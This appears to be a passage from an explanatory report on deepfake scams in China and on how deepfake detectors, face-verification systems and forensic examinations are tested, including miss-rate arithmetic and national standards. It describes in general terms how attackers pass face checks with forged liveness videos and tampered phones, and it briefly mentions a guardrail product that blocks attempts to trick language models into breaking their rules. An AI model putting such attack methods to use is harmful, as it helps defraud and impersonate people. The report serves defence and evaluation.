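Cao doesn't name the checker's developer, and there is no public sign that the Third Research Institute built it. It is also unclear whether the user gets a plain verdict, a probability or a marked-up picture. The form of the result matters because a worried parent may take "no traces found" as proof that a recording is real, even though a good forgery could produce the same result.

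The app only checks pictures and videos that users upload, so it cannot monitor a live video call, as Beijing Daily points out. In the Jinan case, Feng would have had to record the seven-second call, upload the recording and wait for a result before sending the money. He had time to do this while the caller typed, but he would have needed to be suspicious already.

Protection during a call has to run on the phone or inside the calling app. *AI Face-Swapping Scam Protection, Ensuring Safety During Video Calls*, from the Chinese phone maker Honor, describes a feature that shows a notice during a video call. The user has to tap the notice to see the probability that the other person's face is a swap. Other companies are developing software that would warn people automatically, but in November 2026 most were still working with phone makers to introduce it.

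A trainer at a Beijing security company showed the newspaper's reporter a manual test that doesn't require such a phone. When she held her hand upright in front of her swapped face, the hand turned half transparent, and the glasses and mouth seemed to float on the back of it. She suggests finding an excuse to ask a suspicious caller to touch their nose or brush back their hair. Some models can handle these movements, but at a much higher cost. Her company's founder advises hanging up on any call about money, however real the face looks, and then phoning the person or meeting them.

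## How detectors and face-verification systems are tested

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the recordings used to test it, as Bei and colleagues found when they moved detectors between different kinds of data. Buyers therefore need to know how the seller measured accuracy. There are also several kinds of test, and a system that does well in one may do poorly in another.

| What someone tests | What goes in | What they measure | What a good result certifies |
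|---|---|---|---|
| A detector sold as a product | Thousands of real and forged items of known origin | Miss rate, false alarm rate and speed | The detector's performance on that collection |
| A face-verification system | Attacks with forged faces, and honest attempts | How many attacks succeed and how many honest people fail | The resistance of one version of the system to those attacks |
| A recording in a criminal case | One file, with any information about its origin | Traces of forgery in that file | An examiner's opinion on that file alone |

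### The institute's testing centre

The Third Research Institute tests products through a national centre for the quality of network and information security products (国家网络与信息系统安全产品质量检验检测中心). In November 2026 the security company Venustech (启明星辰) announced that its "AI security gateway" had passed the centre's tests. According to the company's notice, 中华网's *启明星辰集团AI安全网关获大模型安全防护围栏产品（增强级）认证* (2026), the gateway controls access to a firm's language models, blocks attempts to trick the models into breaking their rules, and stops sensitive data from leaking, a type of product known in the industry as a guardrail.

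The centre tested the gateway, which isn't a deepfake detector, against a technical specification for guardrails, MSTL-GF-07-041:2026, at the "enhanced" grade. It also applied a 2016 document on penetration testing, in which testers attack a product to look for weaknesses. A deepfake detector could go through the same kind of procedure. The notice is essentially advertising and doesn't include the number of attacks or any error rates.

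There is no publicly known deepfake test report, certificate or set of test criteria from the centre. This is only weak evidence that it does no such testing, because the news of the gateway came from its maker, and a client whose detector did badly would have no reason to publicise the result.

A Shanghai testing centre that belongs to the city, not the institute, offers deepfake checks. 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026) announced its public platform, which opened on 14 September 2026. One part checks for face swaps, synthetic voices and manipulated poses, and another checks whether files carry the labels that GB 45438-2025 requires. The platform's claimed accuracy of at least 95% applies only to judging whether a language model's answers break the rules. The announcement gives no figure for face swaps, and the platform, as a detector, would still need testing itself.

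### Miss rates and false alarm rates

A detector can make two kinds of mistake, and testers count them separately:

miss rate = forged items passed as real ÷ all forged items

false alarm rate = real items called forged ÷ all real items

A hypothetical payment company runs 1,000,000 face checks, 100 of which involve a forged face. Its detector has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 of the forgeries and misses five, but it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest customers. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

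This happens because forgeries are so rare among the checks. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one honest customer in 10,500. The detector's overall accuracy of 99.0% is misleading, because a program that passed everyone would score 99.99%.

Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after an alarm. The company can probably tolerate that many if each alarm only makes the customer type in a code from a text message, but not if each one freezes the customer's account.

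The miss rate matters more when attackers make many attempts. If the Jiaozhou gang had tried each of its roughly 50,000 forged videos once against the invented company's detector, about 2,500 would have got past it.

### A finance standard for testing detectors

The industry-association standard *虚假数字人脸检测金融应用技术规范* (T/ZFIDA 0003-2024) gives detailed instructions for testing detectors of forged faces. 中关村金融科技产业发展联盟, an industry alliance in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, published it in 2024. Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, proposed the standard. The 17 organisations that drafted it include Ant, five banks and a financial technology certification centre, but not the Third Research Institute.

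The tester needs at least 5,000 real images and videos and, in the basic collection, at least 50,000 forged ones. Half of the forgeries are still pictures: face swaps, hand-edited pictures, faces with altered features such as age or hair colour, fully generated faces, and combinations of these. Another 10,000 are silent videos of faces blinking, nodding or making other movements, and 15,000 are videos with speech. The standard also calls for a range of ages and skin tones, masks and sunglasses, poor lighting, and dirty lenses.

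At those minimum numbers, a program that called everything forged would be about 91% accurate. The standard deals with this by adding a second measure, which fixes the false alarm rate before it counts the misses:

1. The detector gives every item a risk score, and the tester ranks the real and forged items separately.
2. The tester chooses what share of real faces must pass. The recommended share is 90%.
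3. The score that lets exactly this share through becomes the threshold. With 5,000 real faces, the 500 with the highest scores fail.
4. The tester applies the threshold to the forged items and counts how many the detector catches. This share is the recall, and the miss rate is whatever remains.

The procedure stops a seller from choosing a threshold that makes its product look better. But if 90% of real faces pass, the false alarm rate is 10%. At that rate, the invented payment company would wrongly flag 99,990 customers, and even if it caught all 100 forgeries, only about one alarm in a thousand would be for a forgery. A bank would almost certainly choose a threshold that flags fewer real customers, and would then catch fewer forgeries than the test result suggests.

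The tester also checks how hard the forgeries are by running several detectors over the collection before the real test. About 30% of the forgeries should be easy, with four-fifths of the detectors scoring them above 0.8. Half should score between 0.3 and 0.7, and the remaining 20% should score below 0.2, so that most detectors take them for real. This mix makes it difficult for a detector to pass on crude fakes alone, although the tester would have to repeat the check as detectors and forgery tools change.

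The treatment of unfamiliar forgeries is weaker. The standard measures generalisation by how far accuracy A changes when the tester brings in new forgery methods:

D = |A_new − A_base| / A_base

A detector that falls from 95% to 76% has a D of 0.2. Because the formula ignores the direction of the change, a detector that improved on the new material would get a worse D than one that stayed the same. This is a small flaw. A bigger problem is that this test is optional, as is the one for blur, noise and compression, while the speed test is compulsory.

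Detectors can earn one of five grades, from "basic" to "leading". The top grade requires every capability, including those covered by the optional tests, but a product with a low grade may never have been tested on a new kind of forgery. The higher grades also depend on reaching an "industry-leading" level, for which T/ZFIDA 0003-2024 sets no numerical threshold. A buyer would learn more from a detector's recall and false alarm rate than from its grade.

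### Face-verification systems under attack

A face-verification system can be weak even if its detector is good. In many apps, the phone records the face and a server decides whether to accept it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that researchers had mostly examined whether the server's models could withstand attack and had paid less attention to the rest of the procedure.

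The police tests of face verification that became public in August 2023 covered messaging, live-streaming, social networking, shopping and payment apps, Hunan Today reports. The police chose apps with many users in China and obvious problems. When they found weaknesses, they told the operators to improve their protection and face-recognition algorithms.

The report credits the police and "state key laboratories and other units". The Third Research Institute could be one of the other units, since this kind of testing is close to its usual work, but no available source names it as a participant. The police did not publish the names of the apps, the number of attacks or how many succeeded. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses were or whether the repairs worked.

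A case from the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court shows that the problem persisted in 2026. Two people obtained strangers' photographs, phone numbers and identity details, and made forged videos that passed a shopping platform's face check. 马, 于 and 王 (2026) report in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！* for China National Radio that the pair sold the delivery addresses and shopping-cart contents they found in the accounts. They also took money to pass real-name checks for others. The court held at first instance that they had violated many people's personal information rights and harmed the public interest.

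Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan, told the broadcaster that an attacker with a photograph of the victim can usually pass the face match. The app must then rely mainly on liveness detection to stop the attacker, and generated video has become good at reproducing the movements and coloured reflections that apps require. Testers therefore learn little from attacks that use printed photographs or random faces. They need forgeries that show the account holder's face and respond to the app's instructions.

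Zhang also noted that with some phones, especially cheap or modified ones, there is no guarantee that nobody has tampered with the picture on its way to the server, and that a platform may find it too expensive to run its most thorough checks on every login. So a realistic test has to include untrustworthy phones and use the platform's everyday settings. If every available check is switched on for the test, the result won't reflect the service that customers use.

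In *“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级*, an article for Science and Technology Daily, 崔 (2026) reports advice from Wei Jiaqi, an expert at the security company Tianyi. Wei adds that testers should not rely only on known attack samples, but should also include the newest generators, unfamiliar forgery methods and combinations of attacks, and turn real cases into new test scenarios. This advice is sensible, but changing the tests makes results harder to compare, since a system that passed in spring and one that passed in autumn will have faced different attacks. A laboratory could keep a fixed set of attacks for comparison and add a changing set.

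Ingenium's *FaceTec 3D FaceScan Level 2 IAD (CEN High) evaluation* (2025), a letter from a British biometrics laboratory posted by the product's maker, shows how narrow a certificate can be. Injection attack detection (IAD) means noticing when someone feeds a system false images in place of the camera's own. The laboratory tested version 9.7.92 of the software on one model of Samsung phone, and an update or a cheaper phone could change the outcome. But the laboratory did identify what it tested, which the Chinese police did not do in 2023.

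Independent testing is useful because sellers have an interest in the result. Penn State's *Deepfakes expose vulnerabilities in certain facial recognition technology* described research, first posted in 2022, which found that systems using one common method of detecting a live user were highly vulnerable to deepfakes. Both the products and the forgeries have changed since then.

Zhang mentioned two Chinese national standards, one setting technical requirements for remote face recognition systems (信息安全技术 远程人脸识别系统技术要求) and one on the security of face data. He did not say who drafted them, so his remarks don't show whether the institute helped draft them.

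An international testing standard, ISO/IEC 26655, is at an early stage. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists it as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. The standard will set out how to measure the detection of deepfake attacks on biometric systems and how to report the results, so that others can repeat and compare the tests. It will not cover the security of the system as a whole, so a product could do well under the standard and still fail in a case like Hangzhou's if the weakness was in the phone or the app. ISO names the responsible committee in its project description but does not name any drafting organisations.

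### Examining one recording in a criminal case

A court usually needs to know about one particular file, and two recommended national standards for examining such files took effect on 1 June 2025. State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45429-2025* (2025) gives the general rules for examining forged images of people. It covers deepfakes, ordinary tampering, images with tiny changes meant to mislead a face-recognition program, and masks or photographs held up to a camera. Companion standards cover tracing an image's source, examining it under different kinds of light, and describing features that help explain a result.

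The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45430-2025* (2025) sets out the procedure for examining deepfakes. The examiner first preserves the file and extracts the material to examine, then checks the metadata. The examiner's equipment includes a tool for computing a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. The examiner then searches for deepfake features, which the standard defines as signs related to particular forgery platforms, algorithms or models. The examiner analyses, compares and evaluates these features, then gives an expert opinion based on all the evidence.

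The ministry's forensic identification centre is listed first among the 15 organisations that drafted GB/T 45430-2025. The list also includes Tsinghua University, several police bodies and the companies SenseTime and RealAI, but not the Third Research Institute. Some of the same organisations helped draft GB/T 45429-2025, but the English preview of that standard omits the beginning of the list of drafters, so it is unclear whether the institute was involved.

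Zeng Jinhua of the Academy of Forensic Science, who helped draft the general rules, demonstrated an examination to a reporter in 央视新闻's *如何发现隐藏在声音、视频背后的伪造痕迹？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. He played a video meeting with three participants, two of whom were face swaps. The third was real and looked fake only because his picture was poor. Examined frame by frame, the swapped faces had eyes that never closed completely when they blinked, and part of a tooth and a bit of hair disappeared.

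His colleague Geng Puyang did something similar with sound. Every recording device adds its own faint noise. In one sample, the noise around 6,000 to 7,000 hertz changed halfway through a sentence because someone had inserted words from another device. In another, the same short phrase appeared twice with an identical spectrum. A person never says a phrase exactly the same way twice, so one of the two had to be a copy. Neither finding required a neural network, and both are easy to explain to a judge.

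Zeng said it is fairly easy to prove that something is fake and much harder to prove that it is real. Sending a file over the internet can lower its quality and erase traces of forgery, and a forger may remove others on purpose. Even after trying all the professional tools on the market, an examiner can only report having found no sign of synthesis or editing.

An automatic detector can be much more useful in this setting than at the invented payment company, because people usually send a recording for examination when they already doubt it. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 disputed recordings are forged. With the same error rates, the detector would catch 475 forgeries and wrongly flag five real recordings, so about 99% of its alarms would be right. But the examiner would need error rates measured on similar material, because rates from clean test videos may be far too optimistic for a clip that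 several people have forwarded.

### What NIST and the British government publish

NIST, the US government's standards institute, explains how it builds its tests but gives few results. According to NIST's *GenAI*, its 2026 deepfake project starts with realistic faces of people who do not exist, to avoid using real people's likenesses. The researchers swap faces and bodies, change the context of pictures, and add alterations designed to fool detectors while the image still looks real to people. They then run the forgeries through face-verification systems to check that the forgeries reflect the tactics criminals use.

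The project's description also reports that detectors perform 45–50% worse in operation than in academic tests. NIST takes the figure from earlier work, and its summary doesn't specify which measure of performance fell or give scores for individual detectors. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a related programme, which the American government's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST consider turning into a formal guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark.

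The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, from February 2026, describes a four-day Deepfake Detection Challenge hosted by Microsoft. More than 350 participants, including Interpol, had to identify real, fake and partly manipulated recordings in scenarios such as election security, organised crime and impersonation. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, the challenge also included benchmark tests. Neither account gives the size of the test set, an error rate or the name of a detector that did well.

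The British government has promised an evaluation framework that will test leading detectors against fraud, sexual abuse and impersonation, and says it will use the framework to set expectations for industry. Buyers can currently learn more about constructing a test from NIST than from the British announcements, but they can't use either to choose a product. Governments have a reason to withhold some test results, since a list of the forgeries each detector missed would help criminals. They could publish overall miss and false alarm rates with much less risk.
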